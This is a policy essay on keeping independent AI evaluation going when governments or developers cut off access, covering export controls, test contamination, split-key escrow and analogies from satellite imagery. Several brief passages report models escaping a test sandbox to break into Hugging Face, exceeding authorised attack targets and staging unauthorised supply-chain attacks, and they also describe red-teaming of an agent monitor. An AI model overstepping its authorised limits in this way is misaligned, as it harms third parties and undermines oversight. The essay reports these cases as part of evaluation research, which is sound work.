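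Access came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions, and Anthropic described the organisations as American. On 30 June the Commerce Department wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not because Anthropic was still working out with the government which foreign partners could have it.

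### Whether any evaluator was exempt

No public document names an evaluator that the US government exempted. British officials asked Washington for an exemption, but *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 15 June that they had got little. A week later, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) said the request was likely to fail. The EU received an offer of access to Mythos in early June and lost it within days, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026). The same article includes foreign safety institutes among those that such limits shut out.

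The US centre kept some access, and it needed no exemption because the order applied to foreigners. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and an improved classifier. The company trained that classifier after the order and described the tests on 30 June, so the centre must have been testing while the public had no access to Fable. Anthropic may also have kept a private connection open for another American tester, but neither the company nor any such tester has said so.

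According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The public has only the company's word for this, because officials had told the centre that same month to pause its own reports on American models. The UK institute had done its testing before the launch, so the order didn't deprive the public of that work, but it did prevent follow-up. For eighteen days the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and apparently nobody independent of both could run the model and report what they found.

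Working with a second developer would have been only a partial defence. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. METR, an American organisation, still published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that month. But one government was limiting the newest models of two leading developers, so evaluators who worked with both could still lose access to both for the same reason.

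### The British episode of September and October

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The Financial Times then reported that the UK institute had not received the model for testing, although comparable American organisations had. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that it lacked access. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen the group.

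On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) interprets the request as covering these models, but it is unclear whether the institute saw any of them before release.

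A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A government that expects a new model to expose flaws in its networks has good reason to look for them first. The US also had the means to do so, since Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Going second need not hurt the UK institute, provided the developer waits for both countries to test the model. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, for example, before its release on 3 September. The delay does harm if a company releases a model once US testing is finished but before the institute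 has begun.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters relayed the report in a story that The Straits Times ran as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but got no immediate response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. No public text of the request or its withdrawal seems to exist.

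| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The US barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June | Anthropic, lawyers' accounts of the letter, and an official's confirmation |
| The licence requirement ended on 30 June | The Commerce Department's letter, as quoted in the press |
| A report by Amazon researchers led to the order | Anthropic; an unnamed official spoke only of "another company" |
| The UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch | The Financial Times, and the institute's director on the lack of access |
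| The White House caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Inference; Anthropic has given no reason |
| The White House asked for American tests first | Unnamed American sources, and an unnamed British official |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph alone |

Observers disagreed about whether this was a single setback for the institute or the start of a decline. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote that a British AI strategy relying on the UK institute for more than two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the UK institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right about capacity, American testing is a poor replacement for British testing,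 even apart from the question of who will publish the results.

AISI kept working with models it already had, and on 28 September it published a new evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model had carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. So the request put future access in doubt but did not end all current access. Still, CNBC's sources said the government now had to approve which partners received the strongest models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

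### When a government cuts off satellite images

The United States has similar powers over satellite images, and has restricted access either by using them or by other means. In March 2025, while Washington was pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, the satellite operator Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government portal for commercial images. The government had bought the images and stopped sharing them; Maxar had not cancelled a contract with Ukraine. On 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia, the US government agreed to resume intelligence sharing.

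American law goes further. A private American operator needs a licence from the Commerce Department, and the government can order licence holders to limit what they photograph or sell when national security or foreign policy requires it. The government has often preferred to restrict images without issuing an order. In 2001 the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of Afghanistan, which kept them off the market. In April 2026 Planet told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, at the US government's request. Like the reported request about the UK institute, this one went to a company that needs the government's goodwill.

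Some customers could turn to other sources. Ukraine was already getting radar images from ICEYE, a Finnish company, and France said it was still sharing its own intelligence. These were imperfect substitutes, but they showed the same roads and Russian positions. Foreign suppliers have even led American regulators to loosen their rules. A 1996 law forbids American operators to sell images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign companies. Regulators kept the limit at two metres per pixel until 2020, then allowed images as sharp as 40 centimetres per pixel because foreign companies were already selling images much sharper than the old limit.

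In June 2026, people who wanted an AI model to write code could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Evaluators could not, because testing GPT-5.5 doesn't show whether Fable 5 can break into a network. An evaluator needs another way to reach the same model, and in June every route depended on one American company and the US government.

### Which other routes would have survived

| Route | Export order, June | Mythos 5.1 withheld, September |
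|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Yes, for comparison only | Yes, for comparison only |
| Testing after release | No | Only on Fable 5.1, with safeguards on |
| Legal protection for researchers | No | Only on Fable 5.1, with safeguards on |
| Legal power to demand access | Probably not | Perhaps for the EU; Britain had no such power |
| Assessors inside the developer | Perhaps, if they were American | Probably, if they were American |
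| Standing exemption for named evaluators | Yes, if the US honoured it | Only if it also covered informal requests |

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and the planned American review before release doesn't cover such models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). But an evaluator who has only open models is always testing something weaker than the leading systems. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports an estimate by Andrew Strait, a senior official at the UK institute, that open models might be five to seven months behind. Evaluators can use results from open models to warn defenders about what will soon be freely available, but not to show whether a new closed model is safe to release.

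Open-weight models could still have helped in June. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same flaws Fable had found, and one of the models it named was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. Any laboratory with the Amazon report and enough computing power could have checked the claim about Kimi without asking either side, though not whether the same trick could get anything worse out of Fable.

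**Testing after release** is the easiest second route to arrange. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns against treating early access as inherently better, because tests before release reveal little about how a model performs in real operations. But testing after release requires a model that the public can use. In June the public had Fable 5 for only three days before Anthropic switched it off, and it did not return until 1 July. Mythos 5 and, in September, Mythos 5.1 went only to selected organisations.

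Anthropic released Fable 5.1 alongside Mythos 5.1. If the two share an underlying model, as their predecessors did, British testers could learn something about Mythos 5.1 by testing Fable 5.1. They would learn least about the abilities that worried people most, including cybersecurity. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless cybersecurity requests along with the harmful ones, and it sent the blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. An evaluator who ignored the notices about this could score Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

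Independent researchers who test public models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed two "safe harbours", under which developers would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. After the June order Anthropic announced a programme through which researchers can report ways round Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic reviews those reports, however, and an independent right to test and publish would be more valuable to researchers.

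Such protection guards against developers punishing people for unwelcome results, but it could not have given researchers access to either withheld model. Lawrence Chan's remark about having to stay on companies' good side suggests that the risk of punishment is real, though neither episode tested it. Protection also adds testers who have no agreement to lose, so the whole group depends less on a few contracts.

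The EU AI Office has the legal power to require information from developers and to evaluate their general-purpose models, using outside experts if it wishes. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold for which models the American government previews. The UK institute has no similar powers, and the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said after the September reports that a body relying on volunteers "has no teeth".

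A legal power to demand access can overcome a company's reluctance, but it works badly when another state objects. If the AI Office had demanded Fable 5 on 13 June, Anthropic would have had to break either European or American law, and its offices and computers are mostly in America. In September the White House had only made a request, and a legal duty to the EU would have given Anthropic a good reason to decline it. But the EU's powers apply to models on the European market, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so an EU demand might have failed. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

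The newest route is to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as a developer's employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

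The heads of both companies have since committed to hosting such assessors, and Anthropic's has promised a continuing arrangement. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend settling the terms in advance. Assessors would get any further information they request unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. They would publish detailed reports at least every three months, and the company could remove sensitive details but not conclusions it disliked. These terms would improve on those of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which OpenAI could veto some of the conclusions. For now they are only recommendations, and the chief executives could withdraw their promises more easily than they could withdraw from a contract.

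An on-site assessor doesn't need a public release, so this route might have survived both episodes. In June, however, access would have depended on the assessor's nationality. The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees, so it would also have barred a British assessor. The letter of 26 June let those employees back in, but it referred to Anthropic's own staff and might not have covered a visiting assessor with the same access. An American assessor could have carried on if Anthropic kept the models running internally. That would have given the public an independent source, provided the assessor was free to publish, but it would have done little for a British government that wanted its own findings.

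Foreign institutes have the most to gain from an agreement with the government that shut them out. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The letter of 26 June, which exempted approved partners and their foreign staff, shows that the Commerce Department can write such an exemption. A standing exemption could name the UK institute and other evaluators in advance, and keep their access open for a fixed period after any new order unless the government gave them a specific reason for cutting it off.

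To help in a case like September's, the agreement would also have to cover informal requests and set a deadline for American testing, after which the institute could begin. Developers would need to agree not to release the model in between. The United States could still break the agreement, but it would have to tell a named ally so, and the public wouldn't have to learn of the decision from unnamed officials three weeks after a launch.

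## Keeping tests and tools in more than one place

Evaluators who have access to a model still need a good test, and many of the best tests have a single owner who keeps the questions secret. That owner may close down, lose interest, or show the questions to one developer and not its rivals. The obvious protection is to give somebody else a copy, but each copy is one more place from which the questions can leak, and nobody can trust the scores from a leaked test.

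### How a leaked test inflates scores

Suppose a model can solve 40% of a test's questions by reasoning, and has also memorised the answers to a random 30% of them. It gets the memorised 30% right, plus 40% of the remaining 70%, and scores 58%. In general, a model that can solve a share p of the questions by reasoning and has memorised the answers to a random share m scores m + (1 − m)p.

Heavy contamination also makes models harder to tell apart. If two models with true abilities of 40% and 80% have each memorised 90% of the answers, they score 94% and 98%. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a test, the companies may be training on it. Contamination can be more dangerous in tests of safeguards, because a model trained to refuse the test's own questions may still answer similar ones.

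Answers can reach a model even if nobody leaks the test. OpenAI drew the 99 questions of MedChemBench, a new chemistry test, from 117 papers and patents, and cannot rule out that models had already seen that material, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026). A model can also look up answers. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved a mathematics problem that no earlier model had solved, it had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

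Every run also exposes the questions, because an evaluator has to send them to the computer that runs the model. For a closed model, that computer usually belongs to the developer or its cloud supplier. Evaluators can avoid this with open-weight models, though this can have drawbacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another hosting company to protect its questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the host's connection failed so often that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise.

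Developers can search their training data for a test's wording, but outsiders can't, and the search may miss paraphrases or translations. Some test writers put a unique string of characters in their files. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data included the file, but failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that it didn't. Outsiders can often learn more by comparing a model's scores on questions its developer has seen with its scores on questions the developer hasn't seen.

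FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, allows this comparison because OpenAI paid for the test and has seen only part of it. The hardest problems are in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report the results for two OpenAI models.

| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it did not |
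|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Only the last row points towards contamination, and Epoch found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. This is only weakly reassuring, because OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and lacked them for 53, and with groups of that size a difference must reach about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. The Tier 4 results also suggest that the problems Epoch held back may be easier. Running another company's model on both groups would help, because that company has seen neither group, so any difference in the model's scores would reflect the problems themselves.

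### Who could carry on with today's tests

OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the problems to anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI highlighted o3's 25% score on FrontierMath in that announcement.

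Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. One critic in the discussion of *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* pointed out that a company could keep this promise and still gain an advantage, for instance by using the problems to check a model that grades another model's reasoning. Another critic, in the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, wanted the promise in writing because breaking it would then be a bigger legal risk for OpenAI.

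Epoch responded by preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, though OpenAI would still own and receive the problem statements. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was too little, because he wanted OpenAI's model to face problems that nobody at the company had seen. Epoch came closer to his standard with Tier 4, where it withheld 20 of the 48 private problems entirely. It also promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started work. For a later collection of unsolved problems, Epoch sells the programs that check solutions, and it commits on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page to offering them on uniform terms and to nobody exclusively.

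If Epoch closed, OpenAI could continue most of FrontierMath, but the public would depend on OpenAI to grade its own models. A new evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to use the commissioned problems and Epoch's files for the missing solutions. If OpenAI withdrew, Epoch could keep using the existing problems, but it would soon need money for harder ones, since GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

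NIST, the American standards institute, is a more neutral custodian of test data. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps data "sequestered", meaning that the developers of the tested models never receive it. A data provider submits a task and an original dataset that others cannot obtain. Developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores (NIST, 2026). According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, an American category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

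AITE is still tiny. It opened with results from one model on three image tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of these tasks measures the dangers that most evaluators of frontier AI worry about. If NIST dropped the programme, each provider that had kept its original data could take that data to another host, but nobody outside NIST would have the whole collection or the common scoring system. NIST's overview and FAQs mention no second host. The US centre is also part of NIST, so a single cut to NIST's budget could damage both the centre and AITE.

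A contractor holds the 600 questions in DualChem, the chemistry test from Scale AI and the US centre. Scale AI and the centre signed their research agreement in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Sehwag (2026) explains in *Introducing DualChem* that the centre and other government experts helped set the scope and question categories, and that chemists wrote the questions. The test measures how well models answer questions that could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. It is worth protecting because the best models got about 67% right, while people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help.

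According to Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), Scale builds and runs the DualChem tests and the government interprets the results. Scale could therefore continue DualChem without the centre, though it would lose the officials who know which chemistry matters most. The centre would be in a worse position without Scale unless it has a full set of questions and answers, and neither party seems to have said whether it does. Scale also works for leading AI developers, so a change in its business could give it a reason to drop the test or favour a customer. A clause requiring Scale to deposit a complete copy of the test with the government would fix much of this, but only for the American government.

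### Sealed copies and split keys

The simplest remedy is to leave a sealed copy of the test with a second custodian. The owner packs the questions, answers, grading program and instructions into an encrypted file, and gives the file and its key to an organisation that promises not to open it except under conditions set out in a contract, for example if the owner goes bankrupt or has not run the test on a major model for six months. The owner publishes a hash, a short code computed from the file, so that anyone can later check that the custodian opened the same file the owner sealed. An altered file would produce a different code.

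Storage costs almost nothing, so most of the expense is legal work and a few days of staff time each year. The arrangement can still fail if the two sides disagree about whether the conditions have been met, or if a third party owns the questions and refuses permission, as OpenAI could with FrontierMath. The copy may also be out of date. Epoch corrected or removed 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems in June 2026, so a copy sealed that spring would have contained errors in 42% of its problems.

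The custodian could also leak the test. Splitting the key reduces that risk because several organisations must combine their shares to open the file. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. In the two-of-three version, each organisation holds one point on a straight line, and any two points are enough to work out the line and recover the key.

Suppose the key is 42. The owner picks a random slope, here 5, and draws the line y = 42 + 5x. Holder A gets 47, the line's height at x = 1. Holder B gets 52, the height at x = 2, and Holder C gets 57, the height at x = 3. If B disappears, A and C can still recover the key by combining their points. The line rises by 10 over two steps, so its slope is 5, and going back one step from A's point to x = 0 gives 47 − 5 = 42. A alone can't find the key, because lines through a single point can cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems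 use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single share gives no hint of the key.

To illustrate the benefit with invented figures, suppose that each holder has a 10% chance per year of losing or withholding what it holds and a 2% chance of leaking it, all independently.

| Who holds the test | Chance that nobody can use it | Chance that it leaks |
|---|---|---|
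| One evaluator | 10% | 2% |
| Two evaluators, each with a full copy | 1% | 4% |
| Three evaluators, each with a full copy | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| One evaluator, plus a locked copy whose key is split among three others | 0.3% | 2.1% |

In the last row, the locked copy becomes unusable if at least two of the three key shares are lost, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. For a total loss, the evaluator must also lose its own copy, which has a 10% chance, so the combined risk is 0.28%. The chance that at least two of the three holders leak their shares is only about 0.12%, which adds very little to the evaluator's own 2% risk of a leak. The evaluator can store the locked file in many places because it is useless without the key. On these figures, a split key protects better than a second full copy against both loss and leaks.

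The figures make the scheme look safer than it is if the holders are not independent. If two of the three holders are American, a single order from the US government could keep the test locked or open it. A university in Britain, a non-profit in the United States and a public body in the EU would be a safer group. Holders also forget what they hold, and staff leave without passing on passwords.

Opening the file is also irreversible, because whoever rebuilds the key can read and keep everything in it. An owner can limit the damage by dividing the test into batches with a separate key for each, so that a successor can open 100 questions and leave the other 500 sealed. This adds little work, but results from 100 questions are less precise than results from all 600.

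### Second versions and open methods

Two evaluators can protect a test without sharing any questions if each writes its own version to the same specification. Examination boards call these parallel forms. The specification for a chemistry test might fix the number of questions on synthesis and on purification, the mix of difficulty and the rules for marking. A leak spoils only one version, and if one evaluator closes, the other can continue testing immediately. The versions also help expose contamination. If earlier models did equally well on both but a new model does much better on one, the new model has probably been exposed to that version's questions.

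This remedy takes the most work, because someone has to write and check everything twice. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. The two versions may also turn out unequal. Evaluators can check by running both on a range of models and applying item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it on biology tests in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* and found that many tasks no longer provided any information about new models, whose recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. Two versions with the same average difficulty could therefore give different results for a new model if one had more of the hardest questions. Parallel forms also don't protect against a bad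 specification, because both versions inherit its mistakes.

Publishing the method while keeping the questions secret is much cheaper. For FrontierMath, Epoch publishes the instructions it gives to models, the limits on their computing, its code and twelve sample problems. A successor could use these to build a similar test without access to the private files. But it would still have to write the questions, and the samples show developers what kind of problem to practise on.

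Keeping questions secret also prevents outside scrutiny. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that a review done partly by AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The full review put the total at 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. By then companies had been quoting FrontierMath scores for a year and a half. More readers would probably have caught some of the errors sooner. Publication doesn't guarantee this, since one of the public sample problems also contained a mistake, and several models had correctly answered the question as misprinted before Epoch fixed it. Owners of secret tests could pay a few outside experts to check a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. That adds a few people who might leak questions, but the FrontierMath errors suggest the risk is worth taking.

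A few tests work without keeping anything secret. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove statements written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody had the answers, so there was nothing to leak, and anyone can keep a copy of the test. The test shrinks whenever somebody publishes a solution. This approach rarely works for dangerous abilities, because it would be unsafe to post an open question about nerve agents online for anyone to solve.

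### Shared software and hosts

Evaluators also depend on shared tools, and these are mostly safe to copy. Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, sends questions to a model, records the replies and scores them. According to Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), Epoch runs its tests on Inspect and uses Inspect Evals, a public library of tests that volunteers have adapted for Inspect.

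If the UK institute lost its funding, evaluators could still use Inspect, because anyone may copy and change it, but they would lose the institute's maintenance. Epoch upgraded its copy of Inspect twice in seven weeks around the start of 2026, and gave its benchmark a new version number each time. Without a maintainer, evaluators would have to adapt the software to new models themselves, and their versions would slowly diverge. Two organisations might then report different scores for the same model without knowing why.

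As long as evaluators all use the same software, a fault in it could distort many of their results at once. A second organisation with the authority and money to release updates would protect against losing the maintainer, but not against a shared bug. To find such bugs, evaluators could rerun a few tests each year on unrelated software. They should also record which version of the code produced each score, as Epoch's internal system already does.

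Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into during a safety test in July 2026, hosts many public tests. Evaluation software often downloads questions from there at the start of a run. After a break-in, a host may have to go offline for repairs, which would stop any evaluator without a local copy. An intruder who changed an answer key unnoticed could do more harm, since evaluators who downloaded it afterward would get wrong scores. Any private tests stored there could also leak.

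The breach was unusual because a test of one model endangered a service that other evaluators rely on, and similar breaches may follow. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, but evaluators will also have to test models that are more likely to exceed their authorised targets.

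Public tests are easy to protect at almost no cost. Evaluators can keep local copies, store a second set with an unrelated host, and publish the hash of each file somewhere else, so that an intruder who changes a file cannot also change the hash that would reveal it. Private tests should be on a shared host only if they are encrypted and the keys are kept elsewhere.

### How Landsat recovered its missing images

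The Landsat programme dispersed its data by accident. Its early satellites could store little, so they had to send most images straight down to a ground station within range. Other countries built their own stations and paid a fee to receive and distribute the data (*Global Landsat archive status consolidation and direction*). They had no duty to send the United States a copy (AmeriGEOSS, *LandSat Historical International Ground Stations*). Officials later estimated that about two-thirds of the data collected between 1972 and 1999 had stayed at stations around the world, largely unused (USGS, *Landsat Global Archive Consolidation Initiative Ingests 5 Millionth Scene*).

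In 2010 the US Geological Survey began gathering these images into its own archive in South Dakota, an effort called the Landsat Global Archive Consolidation. By December 2025 foreign stations had contributed more than 6.4 million scenes from Landsat 4 to 7, according to USGS's *Landsat Global Archive Consolidation WRS 2 Scenes*. A station at Maspalomas in Spain recorded one of the recovered images, which shows a strip of Mauritania on 6 November 1987. NASA says the American archive would otherwise have had no copy.

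Dispersal helped because the foreign stations had their own budgets and uses for the images, so they could keep them whatever happened to the American programme. But much of what they held was unique, so a fire at one station could have destroyed the only record of a region. The network was therefore better protected against losing the whole collection than against losing part of it. Sequestered datasets like those in AITE would carry the same risk if each had only one custodian.

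The images were also hard to reuse. Stations had saved them in different formats, and sometimes nobody knew which format a closed station had used. Tapes had aged, and the machines that could read them were obsolete. Some data may be irrecoverable, according to USGS's *Landsat Global Archive Consolidation* page. Adopting a common format and requiring stations to send a copy to the central archive would have avoided much of the recovery work, and would have cost far less in 1985 than in 2010.

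A sealed AI test could soon become unreadable, because the software used to run it changes every few weeks. Its custodian should store the exact version of the testing software with the questions and practise a recovery once a year. The holders would open one small batch, run it on an old open-weight model whose score is already on record, and check whether the result matches. The other batches would stay sealed, and no developer would see the questions if the holders used their own computers.

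## Deciding what to publish

Besides secret questions, which are only a small part of their output, evaluators produce write-ups of methods and scores, records of what each model did, and sometimes working attacks. Once they publish something, other people can copy and keep it without permission, so it can outlast the evaluator. But it also reaches people who may misuse it, and nobody can take it back. The best evidence on the value of openness comes from the price of Landsat images.

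### What happened when Landsat images became free

In 1979 a Landsat image cost $200. A 1984 law moved the programme's operations to the private sector in the hope that sales would fund it. According to NASA, the price of a scene then rose from $650 to $2,800, and sometimes to $6,000, and demand fell sharply. According to USGS, EOSAT, the company that ran the satellites, charged $4,000 in 1995. Adjusted for inflation, that was more than nine times the 1979 price, though the newer images were sharper. Virginia Tech owned four or five images, and its teachers reused them in class after class.

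Congress abandoned the commercialisation of Landsat in 1992. When Landsat 7 launched in 1999, the Geological Survey priced its images at $600, enough to cover processing and delivery. In January 2008 officials at the Survey and NASA signed a policy of giving the images away. New Landsat 7 images became free online that July, and the rest of the archive followed in stages over the next seven months.

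The archive sent out 53 scenes a day before the change and 5,775 a day after it. An article in The Conversation by a member of the Landsat science team gives a longer series of figures.

| Measure | While images cost about $600 | After they became free |
|---|---|---|
| Images supplied per year | At most 36,000 | Over 1 million in the first full year, over 20 million in 2017 |
| Scientific publications using Landsat | The 2005 level | More than four times that level in 2017 |

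Gradual improvements in technology cannot easily explain why demand for the images rose about 28-fold in roughly a year when they became free. The internet had replaced posted tapes, and computers had become cheap enough to process large numbers of images. But the internet had been improving for more than a decade by 2008, and the archive was still selling no more than 3,000 images a month. The 1980s are even better evidence of the effect of price, because computing was getting cheaper then too, yet demand fell when the price of images went up.

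The growth after the first year is harder to attribute to the price. Downloads rose another twentyfold by 2017 while the price stayed at zero, so something else must have driven the increase, probably cloud computing, a new satellite in 2013 and software that could process thousands of images automatically. Much of this still depended on free access, since a study of 10,000 images would have cost $6 million at the old price. Downloads also overstate the benefit, because people download free images they never look at. Publications grew far less than downloads, and scientific publishing as a whole was growing too.

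In April 2018 a news report revealed that the Department of the Interior was considering bringing back fees for Landsat images, though the images have stayed free. Fees would have raised little money compared with the value of the data. Selling 3,000 images a month at $600 each brings in $21.6 million a year, while a government advisory committee had put the value of Landsat data to American users at more than $1.7 billion in 2011 alone. (That estimate covers every use of the data, so only part of the value is due to the free policy.) The Landsat science team, whose members use the images, argued against fees in a 2019 journal article, *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*. One of its worries was that fees would endanger the copies that Google and Amazon keep on their cloud services.

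### How a non-profit took over a cancelled record

Those outside copies matter most if the original publisher stops. NOAA used to maintain a database of American weather disasters that had each cost at least $1 billion. It covered 403 disasters from 1980 to 2024, with total costs above $2.9 trillion. In May 2025 NOAA announced that it would no longer update the database. Climate Central, a non-profit research group, hired Adam Smith, the scientist who had run it, and published a revived version that October, after about five months in which nobody had kept the public record up to date. The new version added 14 disasters from the first half of 2025, which had cost about $101 billion in total.

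Climate Central could do this because NOAA had already published most of what a successor needed. The full list of past disasters was online, so new entries could extend the old series. Smith had described the method in a journal article. Many of the inputs came from public bodies such as the Department of Agriculture and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which kept releasing them. Since federal works carry no copyright in the United States, Climate Central didn't need NOAA's permission.

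Publication alone would not have been enough, because some of the data on insured losses comes from private firms and Smith had a good deal of practical knowledge that wasn't written down. A group without him would probably have taken longer and might have produced figures that didn't match the old ones.

An outsider trying to take over from the US centre would find about as much in public, but with worse gaps. CAISI, as the centre was then called, evaluated an open-weight Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It scored the model on nine capability tests, eight of them public, so a successor with enough computing power could rerun those eight. The ninth, PortBench, is a private test of how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

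PortBench also provided the strongest check on the developer's claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 on coding. On a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench the scores were 42% and 61%, and the centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Unless the centre had left copies with someone, a successor to the centre would lack PortBench and the three private tests of safeguards and resistance to hijacking. It would also need the American developers' consent for a fair comparison, because the centre had tested their models with the outer safeguards switched off.

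### The halt of June 2026

Gizmodo reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction to stop publishing. It says the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bureaucratic rivalry may also have played a part. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the June executive order was giving a new group work that the centre already did.

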